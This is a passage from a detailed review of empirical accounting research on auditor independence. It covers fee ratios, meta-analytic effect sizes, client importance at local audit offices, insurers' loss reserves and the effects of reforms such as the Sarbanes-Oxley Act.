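Company A is the greater threat to independence by the fee ratio, but losing it would barely reduce the office's income. Company B supplies a fifth of that income. Company B is still the more important client when consulting has higher margins than auditing. For example, if quasi-rents were 5% of audit fees and 20% of non-audit fees, the office would earn $65,000 a year in quasi-rents from Company A and $700,000 from Company B. The European Union's later cap has the same weakness as the fee ratio because it limits non-audit fees relative to audit fees.

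The ratio could still be useful if particular services damage independence whatever they cost. Habib notes Chung and Kallapur's suggestion that a company with a high ratio is more likely to be buying one of those services. But a company can also have a high ratio because its auditor does little audit work, which keeps the audit fee low. Frankel and colleagues found that higher audit fees were associated with fewer signs of earnings management, the reverse of their result for non-audit fees. Some of the apparent effect of consulting could therefore come from limited audit work.

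Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, repeated the tests with different methods. They adjusted discretionary accruals for each company's profitability, because models of normal accruals often fit very profitable and unprofitable companies badly. The fee ratio still predicted larger accruals, but the link came from accruals that reduced profit. They found no significant link between the fee ratio and either accruals that raised profit or meeting analysts' forecasts.

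This makes the original result less convincing, since managers who press an auditor for leniency usually want higher profits. But it doesn't entirely refute the result, because managers sometimes take an excessive charge in one year so they can reverse it and raise profit in a later one, a practice known as cookie-jar accounting. An auditor that allowed this would be too lenient in both years, but only the second would look suspicious in a test for inflated profits.

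Chung and Kallapur (2003), in *Client Importance, Nonaudit Services, and Abnormal Accruals*, measured dependence by dividing each client's total fees, and separately its non-audit fees, by the audit firm's US revenue and by an estimate of the local office's revenue. None of these measures had a statistically significant link with abnormal accruals. This is more direct and better evidence on client importance than the fee ratio, though the estimates of office revenue were imprecise because audit firms did not publish the figures.

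The three studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Habib converted their estimates of the relationship between the fee ratio and the size of accruals to a common scale, similar to a correlation, on which zero means no relationship. The results were 0.05 for Frankel and colleagues, 0.04 for Ashbaugh and colleagues and 0.04 for Chung and Kallapur. The last result was not statistically significant, but that study had the smallest sample. The main disagreement is about whether the fee ratio measures dependence and whether large accruals in either direction show that an auditor is lenient.

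Larcker and Richardson (2004) found that the positive link between the fee ratio and accruals came from only about 8.5% of the companies they studied. When they used the level of fees instead, companies paying higher fees had smaller accruals. But total fees rise with a company's size and the amount of audit work, so a high total may partly reflect a thorough audit.

### Going-concern opinions, restatements and future fees

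Because accruals are hard to interpret, other researchers studied decisions that auditors make themselves. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, examined 1,158 US companies in financial distress. If consulting fees made auditors lenient, companies that paid higher fees should have received fewer going-concern opinions than others in similar trouble. The researchers found no significant relationship between these opinions and either the fee ratio or total fees. They suggested that the fear of lawsuits and damage to reputation outweighed the benefit of pleasing the client, as DeAngelo's bond and the threat of penalties would predict.

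But the test covers clients whose future fees are worth relatively little, since a company close to bankruptcy may not survive to pay them. The auditor also risks a lawsuit if it gives no warning and the company collapses. Finding that auditors resist pressure from failing clients doesn't show that they resist it from a healthy company that wants them to accept a generous accounting estimate.

Results from other countries are less reassuring. Among 49 bankrupt Australian companies, Sharma and Sidhu (2001) found that those with higher fee ratios were less likely to have received a going-concern opinion. Fargher and Jiang (2008) found a similar pattern in more than 5,000 Australian company-years. But in Britain, Lennox (1999) found that companies with higher fee ratios received qualified opinions more often. Auditors face a greater risk of lawsuits in the US, which could explain some of the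 difference between the US and Australian results, but not the conflict between the British and Australian ones.

The type of non-audit service a company buys from its auditor may matter more than the total fees. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compares companies that later restated their accounts with similar companies that didn't. It uses fee data for 1995 to 2000 that audit firms supplied, which was more detailed than the public filings. Fees for financial information systems and for internal audit work had no significant positive link with restatements. Fees for unspecified services had some positive link. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax services restated less often.

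The tax result fits the idea that auditors learn from other work. Tax specialists examine many of the same transactions as auditors and apply detailed rules to them. Robinson (2008) also found, in a study of 209 companies that filed for bankruptcy, that auditors that earned more from tax services gave more accurate warnings. Restatements are an imperfect measure, however, because an auditor that let an error through has a reason to oppose correcting it later. A compromised auditor's clients could therefore have more errors but fewer restatements.

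Current consulting fees can also fail to show an auditor's incentive to go easy on a client. An auditor that earns nothing from consulting may be lenient in the hope of winning a contract next year, while one that already has the contract may have less to gain. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, therefore looked at what companies spent on non-audit services in the following year. In data from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, they found signs of lower-quality earnings just before some clients increased this spending, but they did not find this pattern in data from after the Act.

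A test of later fees fits DeAngelo's theory better than a test of current fees, since a quasi-rent is future income. But later fees are only a rough guide to what the auditor had hoped for. An auditor might have expected work that never came, and a company with accounting problems might buy more advice the next year to fix them.

### Habib's meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Habib collected 45 published studies, of which 38 used the fee ratio, with about 92,500 observations between them. Most reported a t-statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, or a p-value that Habib could convert into one. The effect size is then

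ES = t / √(t² + df)

where df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of observations minus three. A t-statistic of 2.5 from 2,500 company-years, for example, gives an effect size of about 0.05. Habib then averaged the effect sizes, giving larger studies more weight. A positive number means that higher non-audit fees went with worse reporting or with less trust in it.

The average was 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.015 to 0.027. With this many observations, even an effect that small is highly statistically significant. But a correlation of 0.021 would account for only about 0.04% of the variation in reporting quality. An earlier draft of Habib's paper reported almost the same average and concluded that the overall effect was negligible and that regulators might have restricted non-audit services too much. The published paper puts more emphasis on statistical significance.

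When Habib used total fees instead of the fee ratio, the average across 20 studies was 0.005, which was not significant. Total fees are closer than the fee ratio to what the auditor would lose if the client left, so the positive average for the ratio may have little to do with financial dependence.

The small positive average is hard to interpret because the pooled studies differ from one another. Habib tested for these differences with a statistic called Q, which adds up the squared distance of each study's result from the average, weighted by the study's size. Q should have been about 37 if all 38 studies had estimated the same underlying effect, but it was 118, so the results vary far more than chance would explain. The average combines results for accruals, audit opinions, restatements, bond yields and share prices, and there is no reason to expect non-audit fees to affect all of these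 equally. A method that allowed for real differences between studies would also give a wider confidence interval.

Studies of how investors, lenders and analysts respond to non-audit fees make up about half of the total weight in Habib's meta-analysis. The largest of these covers almost 22,000 company-years, while the smallest study of audit opinions covers 49 companies. Many US studies used the same early fee disclosures, so some companies appear several times. Treating these results as independent makes the average look more precise than it is.

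The evidence on audit opinions is particularly fragile. Habib reports an average of 0.017 for 12 studies in this group, which is just significant. But two of them, Raghunandan (2003) and Liu, Raghunandan and Rama (2009), measured how many shareholders voted against the auditor or abstained, not the auditor's opinion. Removing those two and recalculating with Habib's weights lowers the average to about 0.009, which is no longer significant. For total fees, Habib's average of −0.09 across three studies suggests that auditors were stricter with clients who paid more, but the average becomes positive without Lim and Tan (2008).

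Publication bias could push the average in either direction. Journals usually prefer significant results, but Jere Francis thought that the accounting establishment disliked the findings of Frankel and colleagues and that some academics wanted to publish papers refuting them. Habib calculated that it would take about 4,600 unpublished studies finding no effect to overturn the main result. Missing papers are therefore unlikely to have created the whole correlation, but the calculation doesn't address flaws that the published studies share.

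### Actual reporting and investors' perceptions

Consulting fees can damage independence in appearance even if they do no harm to independence in fact. One way to measure investors' trust in a company's accounts is the earnings response coefficient, which is the change in the company's market value for each dollar of profit above or below what investors expected. Suppose two otherwise similar companies each report $1 million more profit than expected, and the market value of one rises by $10 million and the other by $8 million. Their coefficients are 10 and 8, and investors may trust the second company's accounts less.

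Krishnan, Sami and Zhang (2005) found that share prices responded less to the earnings of US companies with higher fee ratios, and Francis and Ke (2006) found a similar result in more than 16,000 observations. Companies with higher fee ratios also had lower bond ratings (Brandon, Crabtree and Maher, 2004) and higher borrowing costs (Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2008), so lenders seem to have shared investors' concern. In Habib's analysis of total fees, the average for these market studies was positive and significant, while the average for earnings management was close to zero. Habib took this as evidence that non-audit services threatened independence in appearance but not in fact.

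That reading is reasonable, but share prices reflect more than perceptions of the auditor. A company that spends heavily on consulting may be merging or changing its business, which makes this year's profit less useful for predicting next year's. Its share price would then respond less to earnings even if investors trusted the auditor completely. Investors also had no better view of the audit than researchers did. In 2001 and 2002 they were hearing about Enron and the SEC's concerns, and may simply have learned to treat high non-audit fees as a warning.

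Later evidence suggests the reaction to the fee ratio faded. An early version of Ghosh, Kallapur and Moon (2009) used data from 2000 to 2002 and found that investors responded less to the earnings of companies with high fee ratios. The published version covered 2001 to 2006 and found no significant relationship with the ratio, but it found a weaker response to earnings at companies that paid higher total fees. Investors in that larger sample may have been worried about the auditor's dependence on all the fees from a client, which is closer to DeAngelo's theory than a concern about consulting.

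### The services Congress banned

According to Habib, the drafters of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act relied on the study by Frankel and colleagues. Section 201 of the Act prohibits an audit firm from providing nine kinds of service to a listed company it audits:

- bookkeeping and other work on the company's accounting records or financial statements
- designing and installing financial information systems
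- appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial work
- internal audit work that the company outsources
- management functions and human resources
- services as a broker, dealer, investment adviser or investment bank
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit
- any other service that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board prohibits by regulation.

The Act allows other services, including tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. In 2005 the Board added restrictions on aggressive tax planning and on tax services for the client's senior financial managers.

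The fee studies are only part of the case for these bans. A firm that keeps a company's books and then audits them is checking its own work. Fee studies are a poor test of this conflict because a small contract can create as much of it as a large one. The restatement evidence from Kinney and colleagues, though, gave little support to a ban on information systems or internal audit work.

The Enron case is also weaker evidence against non-audit services than it first appears. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $26 million from non-audit work and a similar amount from the audit, so the audit fee alone would have made Enron an important client. DeFond and Francis (2005) argued that there was no evidence that the non-audit work had caused Andersen's failures.

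Data from after the Act cannot show what effect the banned services would have had. A listed company with high non-audit fees in 2010 was buying mostly tax advice and other permitted work. If its accounts look as good as those of a company with low fees, that is evidence only about the permitted services. Audit committees must also approve this work, and any contracts they reject as dangerous never appear in the data. Comparing the years before and after the ban does not isolate its effect, because the Act also created a new audit regulator and gave audit committees control over hiring auditors, and those changes could account for any improvement in the accounts.

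Older data avoid some of these difficulties. US companies also had to disclose non-audit fees for a few years from 1978, long before Enron or the bans. Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, in *Non-Audit Services and Financial Reporting Quality*, used fees from 1978 to 1980 and found that companies buying non-audit services had better-quality earnings, especially if they bought information services. This supports the idea that auditors learn from such work. But companies bought these services before two decades of rapid growth in consulting, and auditors then may have had less income to protect than in 2001.

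## Large clients and the decisions of local audit offices

In *Does Size Matter?*, J. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis compared each client with the others audited by the same local office to estimate how much the auditor would lose if that client left. They found no evidence that offices of the largest audit firms were more lenient with their most important clients, and some evidence that the offices were stricter with them. Most later studies of these offices also found little leniency, but fewer found extra strictness.

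### How an office comes to depend on one client

The largest accounting firms, then called the Big Five, worked through networks of semi-autonomous offices. An office negotiated with the client, ran the audit and issued the report on its own letterhead. If it lost a large client, it might have to cut staff, and its partners could earn less if their pay depended on the clients they served. In 1996 the average office had 13.5 listed clients, but some had only one and the largest had 139.

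The whole firm bears the cost of a bad audit. Suppose keeping a client is worth $1 million to an office, and giving in to the client creates a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost the firm $40 million. The expected cost to the firm is $2 million, so the firm would want the office to refuse. But if the office bears only a tenth of the firm's losses, its expected cost is $200,000 and it gains by giving in.

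Reynolds and Francis named two ways the firms tried to control this problem. Firm-wide rules on accepting and keeping clients stop an office from taking on a company that the rest of the firm considers too risky. Sharing profits between offices gives each partner less to gain from a risky local client. Neither removes the problem entirely, since partners who shared all their profits equally would also have little reason to look after their own clients.

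### The test of going-concern opinions

The draft of *Does Size Matter?* that Francis sent to the SEC in September 2000 started with 6,747 US companies that the largest accounting firms had audited for fiscal 1996. It used the letterhead on each audit report to match the company to one of 499 offices. The version published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* reached the same overall conclusion.

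Few healthy companies receive a going-concern opinion, so the researchers tested only the 2,439 companies that had made a loss, had negative cash flow from operations, or both. Auditors issued going-concern opinions to 224 of them, or 9.2%. The main variable, which they called influence, was an estimate of the client's share of the office's business. The researchers also accounted for each company's size, its risk of bankruptcy, whether it had made losses two years in a row, how its debt had changed and whether it had received a going-concern opinion the year before.

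The coefficient on influence was 1.18, with a p-value of 0.06. A ten-point rise in influence, such as from 5% to 15%, therefore multiplied the odds of a going-concern opinion by e^0.118, or about 1.13. For a company with the average chance of 9.2%, that would mean a rise to about 10.2%. A going-concern opinion the year before multiplied the odds by about 23.

A ten-point difference is also large for this sample. Half of the companies with clean opinions had influence of 3% or less, and three-quarters had 7% or less. Moving a company from the bottom quarter to the top quarter would therefore raise the odds by only about 6%.

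The test is better evidence against leniency than for strictness. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly no change to a 27% rise in the odds of a warning for each ten points. If offices had often withheld warnings from important clients, and the measure of influence were sound, the estimate should have been negative. The result changed little when the researchers removed very small and very large offices or added controls for industry.

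Two features of the test make its results somewhat harder to interpret. About 44% of the companies that received a going-concern opinion had also received one the year before, and repeating a warning takes less courage than giving the first one. The test also controls for whether a company sold assets or raised new money in the following year, on the assumption that the auditor already knew about these plans. But a going-concern opinion can scare off lenders and investors, so these later events may partly result from the opinion they are meant to explain.

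### The test of accruals

The accrual test covered 4,952 companies, including healthy ones. Reynolds and Francis used a version of the Jones model to estimate each company's discretionary accruals, then measured their size regardless of whether they raised or lowered profit. The average size was 8.7% of the company's assets at the start of the year. The coefficient on influence was −0.0386, with a t-statistic of −3.8, so the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance.

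Clients with ten more points of influence therefore had discretionary accruals that were smaller, on average, by about 0.4% of assets. For a company with $100 million of assets, that would reduce an average figure of $8.7 million to about $8.3 million, which is a small difference for such a noisy measure. A company's absolute size mattered much more, since companies with ten times the sales had accruals that were smaller by about 2.3% of assets.

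Other versions of the test gave similar results. Important clients had smaller accruals among companies whose discretionary accruals raised profit, where an auditor's leniency would do the most obvious harm, and also among companies whose discretionary accruals lowered profit. The pattern held for larger and smaller companies, and for those in better and worse financial health.

The researchers read smaller accruals as a sign that auditors had allowed managers less discretion, but the companies may also have needed less of it. An office with few listed clients is often in a smaller city, and its clients may be mature manufacturers and retailers, while a large office in a technology centre audits many fast-growing companies with volatile accounts. The researchers tried controls for broad industry groups, but these would miss much of that variation.

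### What the measure of influence captures

The SEC did not yet require companies to publish audit fees in 1996, so Reynolds and Francis used sales to estimate each client's share of its office's business. They took the natural logarithm of each company's sales and divided it by the sum of the logarithms for all the office's listed clients:

influence = ln(client's sales) / Σ ln(sales of each listed client of the office)

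The formula uses logarithms because the log of sales is highly correlated with audit fees. Fees rise more slowly than sales, since auditing a company with 200 times the sales doesn't take 200 times the work. But logarithms grow so slowly that the formula makes clients of very different sizes look almost equally important.

Suppose an office has one client with sales of $10 billion and four with sales of $50 million each. The study measured sales in thousands of dollars, so the logarithms are 16.1 for the large client and 10.8 for each small one. The large client's influence is 16.1/59.4, or 27%, although it has 98% of the total sales. Each small client's influence is 18%.

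The table compares this office with another that has the same large client and 49 small ones. The last column shows each client's share of fees if fees rose with the square root of sales. This is only an assumption, but it is closer to how audit work grows.

| Office and client | Influence in the study | Share of raw sales | Share of fees under the square-root assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five clients: the $10 billion client | 27% | 98% | 78% |
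| Five clients: each $50 million client | 18% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Fifty clients: the $10 billion client | 3% | 80% | 22% |
| Fifty clients: each $50 million client | 2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The measure ranks some of these clients in the wrong order. A $50 million client in the small office scores six times as high as the $10 billion client in the large one, although the larger company would supply about four times as large a share of its office's fees. An office's only listed client scores 100% however small it is. So the measure largely reflects how few listed clients an office has.

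The study's statistics support this reading. In the going-concern sample, the correlation between influence and the log of a company's sales was only 0.10. Reynolds and Francis took this as a sign that influence was not just a proxy for company size. It also suggests that influence had little to do with which of an office's clients were large.

The score also changes with the units used to measure sales, although a share shouldn't depend on units. The large client in the five-client office would have scored 37% instead of 27% if the study had measured sales in millions of dollars, and 25% if it had used single dollars.

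The study probably used the same formula for whole firms when it reported that the largest client of each Big Five firm was less than 0.2% of the firm's total. The biggest company in the accrual sample had sales of about $164 billion. For that to be less than 0.2% of its auditor's total, the auditor's US clients would have needed combined sales of more than $82 trillion, about ten times the output of the US economy in 1996. The 0.2% figure probably understates how important the largest clients were to their firms, so under DeAngelo's bond, a higher chance of exposure would be needed to deter leniency.

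The average of about 8% for local offices is sounder, but it isn't very informative about large clients. The shares within an office add up to 100%, so the average share across all clients is the number of offices divided by the number of clients. With 499 offices and 6,747 clients, it is 7.4% regardless of the clients' sizes.

The researchers mentioned other sources of error. An office with few listed clients may have many private ones, which would make each listed client less important than it looks. When several offices share the audit of a big company, the measure assigns all of that company's sales to the office that signs the report. The researchers also repeated the going-concern test with influence measured across the whole firm and found no significant link. They took this as support for studying offices, but when a firm has more than a thousand clients, the log formula gives each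 one a tiny score, so the test was unlikely to detect a link even if one existed.

The results are still some evidence against the idea that dependence on a few clients makes auditors lenient. If it did, companies audited by offices with few listed clients should have had larger accruals and fewer going-concern opinions in 1996, and they did not. But the results are weak evidence on how an office treated its largest client compared with its smaller ones. Comparing clients of the same office would have tested this better, because they share the office's location, staff and number of clients.

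Francis drew a stronger conclusion in his letter to the SEC, which was then considering a ban on consulting for audit clients. He wrote that auditors were "tougher" on larger clients and that there was no evidence that dependence on their fees caused leniency. Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the Big Five, though that is no reason to dismiss the study. The study covered only one year and included no data on fees, so it was weak support for advice about them. The paper was more careful than the letter in stating that it did not test whether auditors are less diligent when they check an accounting system that their own firm designed.

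### Tests with disclosed fees

Australian companies had to publish audit fees long before American ones did, so researchers there did not need to estimate them from sales. Craswell, Stokes and Laughton (2002), in *Auditor independence and fee dependence*, calculated how much auditors depended on each client's fees, both for the national firm and for the local office. They tested whether auditors were less likely to qualify the accounts of clients on which they depended more, and found no effect, even when they allowed for non-audit fees.

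Because it uses actual fees, this study is a better test of dependence than the American one. Its results match Reynolds and Francis's finding that auditors did not withhold unfavorable opinions from important clients, but they do not support the idea that auditors were stricter with those clients. Because auditors and clients settle many disputes before publication, a study of opinions can't distinguish an office that persuaded a large client to correct its accounts from one that gave in.

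Lim (2016), in *Reexamining the influence of large clients on office-level auditor reporting decisions*, repeated the American study with newer data, actual fees and an improved model of accruals. Higher-paying clients of the Big Five had larger discretionary accruals, the reverse of the original finding. These clients were no more or less likely than others to receive a going-concern opinion.

It is hard to know why the accrual result reversed, because Lim changed the period, the fee measure and the accrual model together. If the old fee measure explains the difference, auditors may have been somewhat lenient with important clients all along, but if the period explains it, audits or companies changed after 1996. Chung and Kallapur, who also used published fees, had found no significant link between client importance and accruals. *Client Importance and Audit Quality*, however, measured importance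 to the individual partner and found smaller accruals and more going-concern opinions among clients that supplied a larger share of the partner's audit fees.

The evidence is therefore too inconsistent to support a general claim that large firms allow important clients either more or less generous accruals. The results for audit opinions are more consistent, in that none of these studies found that auditors withheld warnings from their most important clients.

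### Insurers' loss reserves

Researchers can avoid the problems with accrual models by studying a single large estimate that every company in an industry has to make. A property insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, sometimes years later. Its accounts must include a loss reserve, an estimate of what it still owes for accidents that have already happened. If an insurer expects to pay $100 million but reserves only $90 million, it looks $10 million richer than it is. Insurers in financial trouble have an obvious reason to reserve too little.

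Gaver and Paterson (2007), in *The influence of large clients on office-level auditor oversight*, studied the reserves of 562 insurers in 1993. Financially weak insurers tended to reserve too little, as earlier research had found, but they did so to a lesser extent when they were important to their auditor's local office. The result held for several measures of importance, so it doesn't depend on one formula the way the 1996 results might.

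This study is probably the most convincing evidence for the view that offices are stricter with important clients. It examines insurers' reserves, which managers had a reason to misstate, and later insurance claims can show whether a reserve was too small. It also looks at weak insurers, where a false reserve could hide an approaching failure.

This finding may not apply to other industries, though. State regulators watch insurers' reserves closely and may have paid more attention to weak insurers that were big enough to matter to an audit office, in which case the auditor would deserve only part of the credit. A follow-up, *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting* (Gaver, Paterson and Pacini, 2012), found that weak insurers also under-reserved less in states where more people could sue a careless auditor. Because the liability rules applied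 to the auditors, this makes it more plausible that auditors influenced the reserves.

### Smaller audit firms

DeAngelo's theory predicts that smaller firms, which have a smaller bond, are more likely to give way to an important client. Studies limited to the largest firms could therefore miss the worst cases.

Hunt and Lulseged (2007), in *Client importance and non-Big 5 auditors' reporting decisions*, studied how client importance relates to the reporting decisions of audit firms outside the Big 5. Zhang (2011), in *Three Essays in Audit Quality*, compared smaller firms with the largest ones before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Zhang divided each client's total fees by the revenue of the office that served it, and tested whether a higher share was associated with larger abnormal accruals. For the smaller firms, the data included 827 client-year observations from 2000 and 2001, and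 4,517 from 2004 to 2007. Zhang excluded former clients of Arthur Andersen because their new auditors may have treated them unusually.

Before the Act, smaller audit firms allowed larger accruals to the clients they depended on more, but this link disappeared afterward. Zhang found no link in either period among clients of the Big Four, the largest firms left after Andersen's collapse.

The early result came mainly from the smallest firms. Zhang separated the next-largest national firms, BDO Seidman, Grant Thornton and McGladrey & Pullen, from the rest. Much like the Big Four, those three did not allow important clients more generous accruals in either period. The smaller firms allowed them before the Act but not afterwards. This fits the bond theory well, although the smaller firms provided only 478 observations from before the Act, and small companies' accruals are especially erratic.

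Zhang attributed the change to the greater risk of lawsuits and penalties under the Act. The Act changed several other things at once, so we can't tell from the timing alone which reform mattered. The later sample was also more than five times as large and may have included different kinds of companies. Even so, a general fault in the accrual model would not easily explain a result that appears only among the smallest firms and only before the reforms.

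Zhang found no link between economic dependence and going-concern opinions before or after the Act. Zhang argues that auditors are more willing to compromise on accruals because accepting a generous estimate within the accounting rules is a less serious lapse than failing to warn investors about a company close to collapse. This could also explain why studies of large firms disagree more about accruals than about opinions. A generous accrual may never attract attention, unlike a missing going-concern warning, which a court can easily see after a bankruptcy.

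### The size of the office

Large offices depend less on any one client, and several researchers have tested whether they also do better audits. *The effect of big four office size on audit quality*, a doctoral dissertation, uses the same sample as a well-known 2009 article by Francis and Yu. The sample contains 6,568 yearly observations from 2003 to 2005 of companies audited by 285 Big Four offices in the United States. Clients of larger offices had smaller abnormal accruals and were less likely to barely meet an earnings target. Larger offices were also more likely to issue going-concern opinions to comparable companies.

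Choi, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Audit Office Size, Audit Quality, and Audit Pricing*, reached a similar conclusion with US data from 2000 to 2005. They measured an office's size by its number of clients and by its total audit fees. On both measures, clients of larger offices had smaller abnormal accruals and paid higher fees. The higher fees suggest that companies were willing to pay for something large offices offered, though big-city wages may explain part of the difference if the controls did not fully capture them.

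Large offices could do better audits because they are more independent or because they know more. Their staff have experience with more listed companies and can ask nearby colleagues about unusual transactions. In the dissertation, office size still mattered after controls for each client's size relative to its office. That result is only weak evidence for expertise, because a client's share of an office's business depends so heavily on the office's size that statistical methods can't cleanly separate the two.

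These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Reynolds and Francis. Their measure of influence is high mainly in offices with few listed clients, so their accrual result implies that companies audited by small offices had smaller accruals. Choi and colleagues found the opposite a few years later. The two studies used different periods, controls and accrual models, and small offices may have become worse compared with large ones. It is also possible that neither relationship is stable.

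Office size also complicates later studies of client importance. Dividing a client's fees by its audit office's total fees gives high importance scores to clients of small offices. If small offices do weaker audits because they lack experience, a researcher could find larger accruals among these clients and wrongly attribute them to a loss of independence. This could partly explain Lim's accrual result.

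Large offices may also start with safer clients. *Does office size matter in client acceptance decisions?* (2022) examined the listed clients of the Big Four from 2003 to 2012 and found that large offices were less likely to accept companies with high audit risk. The difference was greatest between 2003 and 2007, when new rules on auditing internal controls left the firms short of staff. An office that can turn away companies with doubtful accounts will have clients with cleaner accounts, even if it audits them no more strictly than other offices would.

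This explanation works less well for going-concern opinions, since offices with safer clients should issue fewer of them. Results therefore depend on how well a study measures clients' financial health. *Auditor size and going concern reporting* (2018) traced conflicting results on larger auditors to poor controls for clients' health, and found that larger auditors were more likely to issue these warnings once the controls were adequate. That study looked at auditor size in general, but comparisons of offices also need adequate controls for clients' health.

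### The cost of losing a major client

An audit office that loses a well-known client may lose more than that client's fees. *Consequences of Audit Office Reputation Shocks* (Francis, Mehta and Zhao, 2015) examines what happened when one of the largest companies in an industry changed auditors. Its 31,262 yearly observations from 2001 to 2013 include 237 cases in which an office lost such a client and 257 in which an office gained one. The offices belonged to the Big Four, Grant Thornton or BDO Seidman.

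In the year after an audit office lost a major client, its other clients in the same industry were 66% more likely to dismiss it than clients of offices that had lost no major client. After an office gained a major client, companies in that client's industry were 68% more likely to hire it. The researchers describe this as herding, in which companies treat a prominent company's choice as a sign of which auditor is best. They found no such effect when an office lost a less prominent client, so declining quality at the office is a less likely explanation. According to the published version, *Audit Office Reputation Shocks from Gains and Losses of Major Industry Clients* (2017), the effect lasted two years and did not spread to other industries or to the firm's other offices.

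A 66% increase in the rate at which clients leave can still mean that few clients leave. If 6% of an office's clients in an industry would normally leave each year, the rate would rise to about 10%. An office with ten other clients in that industry would lose an average of one in the next year, instead of 0.6.

The effect on fees could cost an office more. Most of the offices that lost a major client also lost their position as the leading auditor of that industry in their city, and their fees from other clients in the industry fell by 10.1%. For example, if the major client paid $3 million a year and quasi-rents are 5% of fees, losing it costs the office $150,000 a year. If ten other clients in the industry pay $500,000 each, a 10.1% cut in their fees costs another $505,000 a year, because the office's costs don't fall to match.

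Based on these numbers, an office that lost the client would lose much more than the client's share of fees, because some other clients would follow it out and the rest would pay less. This would make the major client's threat to leave more powerful, whereas in DeAngelo's theory the other clients are supposed to protect independence. These losses would also come soon after the departure, while a scandal over a lenient audit might never happen.

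But other companies may not follow a client that leaves because its auditor was strict. Francis and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the auditor resigned, the client had just received a going-concern opinion, or the client obtained both a lower fee and worse earnings quality from its new auditor. They found no tendency for other companies to follow these clients. If other companies can recognise a client that is shopping for a lenient auditor, the audit office loses only that client and may gain a reputation for firmness.

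This evidence is too weak to be reassuring. The excluded cases made up only about 10% of the changes, or roughly 55, so the test could easily have missed an effect. Other companies also usually can't tell why a client left. When Apple replaced KPMG with Ernst & Young in 2009, it described a regular five-year review and a competition between several firms in its public filing, but gave no reason for the choice. A company that left its auditor over a disputed accrual could publish much the same account.

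The study also found that audits of the office's other clients in the industry improved after a major client left and got worse after one arrived. The researchers attribute this to staff time, since an office that loses a large audit has staff to spare. The effect came from the smaller three-quarters of offices, where the departing client had supplied about 26.5% of the office's audit fees, compared with 7.4% in the largest quarter. An important client can therefore make an office's other audits worse by keeping its staff busy, even if no auditor gives in to pressure.

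## When important clients get stricter or more lenient audits

An important client gives its auditor more income to protect, but it is usually a large company, and a failed audit of a large company harms the auditor more. The signs of stricter audits that Reynolds and Francis found could mean that auditors feared this harm more than they wanted to keep the fee. They could also have causes that have little to do with independence. Researchers can test some of these explanations by studying what happened when the law changed, and others by studying the partners who signed the audit reports.

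### Explanations for stricter audits

When a large company collapses, more investors lose money and can sue, and regulators and newspapers take more interest. An auditor may therefore be stricter with a large client to avoid lawsuits and damage to its own reputation.

An audit firm may also give its biggest clients more hours and its most experienced staff. Experienced staff would find more errors than a junior team, even if they were no more willing to stand up to management. The firm may have senior people from outside the office check these audits, so that the partner who would lose the client no longer decides alone.

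Auditors could also appear stricter with important clients than they are if they refuse or drop large companies with doubtful accounts, much as large offices seem to turn away risky companies in general.

These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What researchers should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Fear of lawsuits and lost reputation | Audits of important clients become stricter when penalties rise and more lenient when they fall |
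| More effort and better staff | Auditors correct more errors of every kind, including errors that understate profit |
| Closer internal review | Strictness rises sharply at the client size where the firm starts to require an outside review |
| Declining risky clients | Risky large companies lose their auditors, and those that remain need fewer warnings |

Outsiders rarely see audit hours, corrections or internal review rules, so there is little direct evidence on effort and review, but there is some on risky clients. *Client Influence and Auditor Independence Revisited* found that auditors of risky companies were, on average, more likely to resign from those most important to their office. The small accruals among important clients could therefore be partly due to auditors dropping the worst cases. As with large offices, though, these resignations can't easily explain extra going-concern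 opinions.

Resigning from a client that pays a large fee is a sign of independence, but a limited one, because the auditor can avoid a public dispute and investors may never learn what worried it.

### China before and after its reforms

A change in the law can raise the penalty for a bad audit without changing how much the auditor earns from each client. In *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China*, Chen, Sun and Wu (2010) used legal and regulatory changes that made China's markets friendlier to investors, comparing 1995–2000 with 2001–2004. They measured how important each client was to the individual auditor and to the local office. They treated a modified opinion as a sign of strictness. A modified opinion is any audit report that departs from the standard clean wording, for example by objecting to part of the accounts.

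In the earlier period, individual auditors were less likely to issue modified opinions to their more important clients, but in the later period they were more likely to do so. An analysis of regulatory penalties supported both results.

Tougher enforcement could reverse the relationship. Suppose, for example, that an important client is worth $1 million in future quasi-rents, and an auditor caught being lenient with it would pay $10 million in penalties. For a minor client, both figures are a tenth as large.

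| Chance of exposure | Expected gain from leniency, important client | Expected gain from leniency, minor client |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| 15% | −$500,000 | −$50,000 |

When enforcement is weak, an auditor is more tempted to favour an important client than a less important one. Strong enforcement makes favouring the important client the greater risk, even though the auditor depends on that client just as much.

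This is the best evidence that legal and regulatory risk can determine whether auditors favour important clients. A permanent tendency for big companies to keep better accounts would not explain why the relationship changed direction. However, it changed direction only once, and anything else that changed in China around 2001 could have contributed. Reforms can also lead audit firms to review large audits more closely, so the result doesn't show whether individual auditors became more cautious or their firms gave them less freedom.

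Important clients of an office also received fewer modified opinions before 2001, but this finding was less reliable because it depended on the statistical model and on which companies were in the sample. The signing auditor's incentives may have mattered more than the office's.

### US offices before and after 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a new US audit regulator, added criminal penalties and imposed bans on consulting services. Li (2009), in *Does Client Importance Affect Auditor Independence at the Office Level?*, compared 1,681 financially distressed companies in 2001 with 1,780 in 2003. To measure each client's importance, Li divided the fees it paid by the fees the local audit office earned from all its listed clients, doing this separately for audit fees, non-audit fees and total fees.

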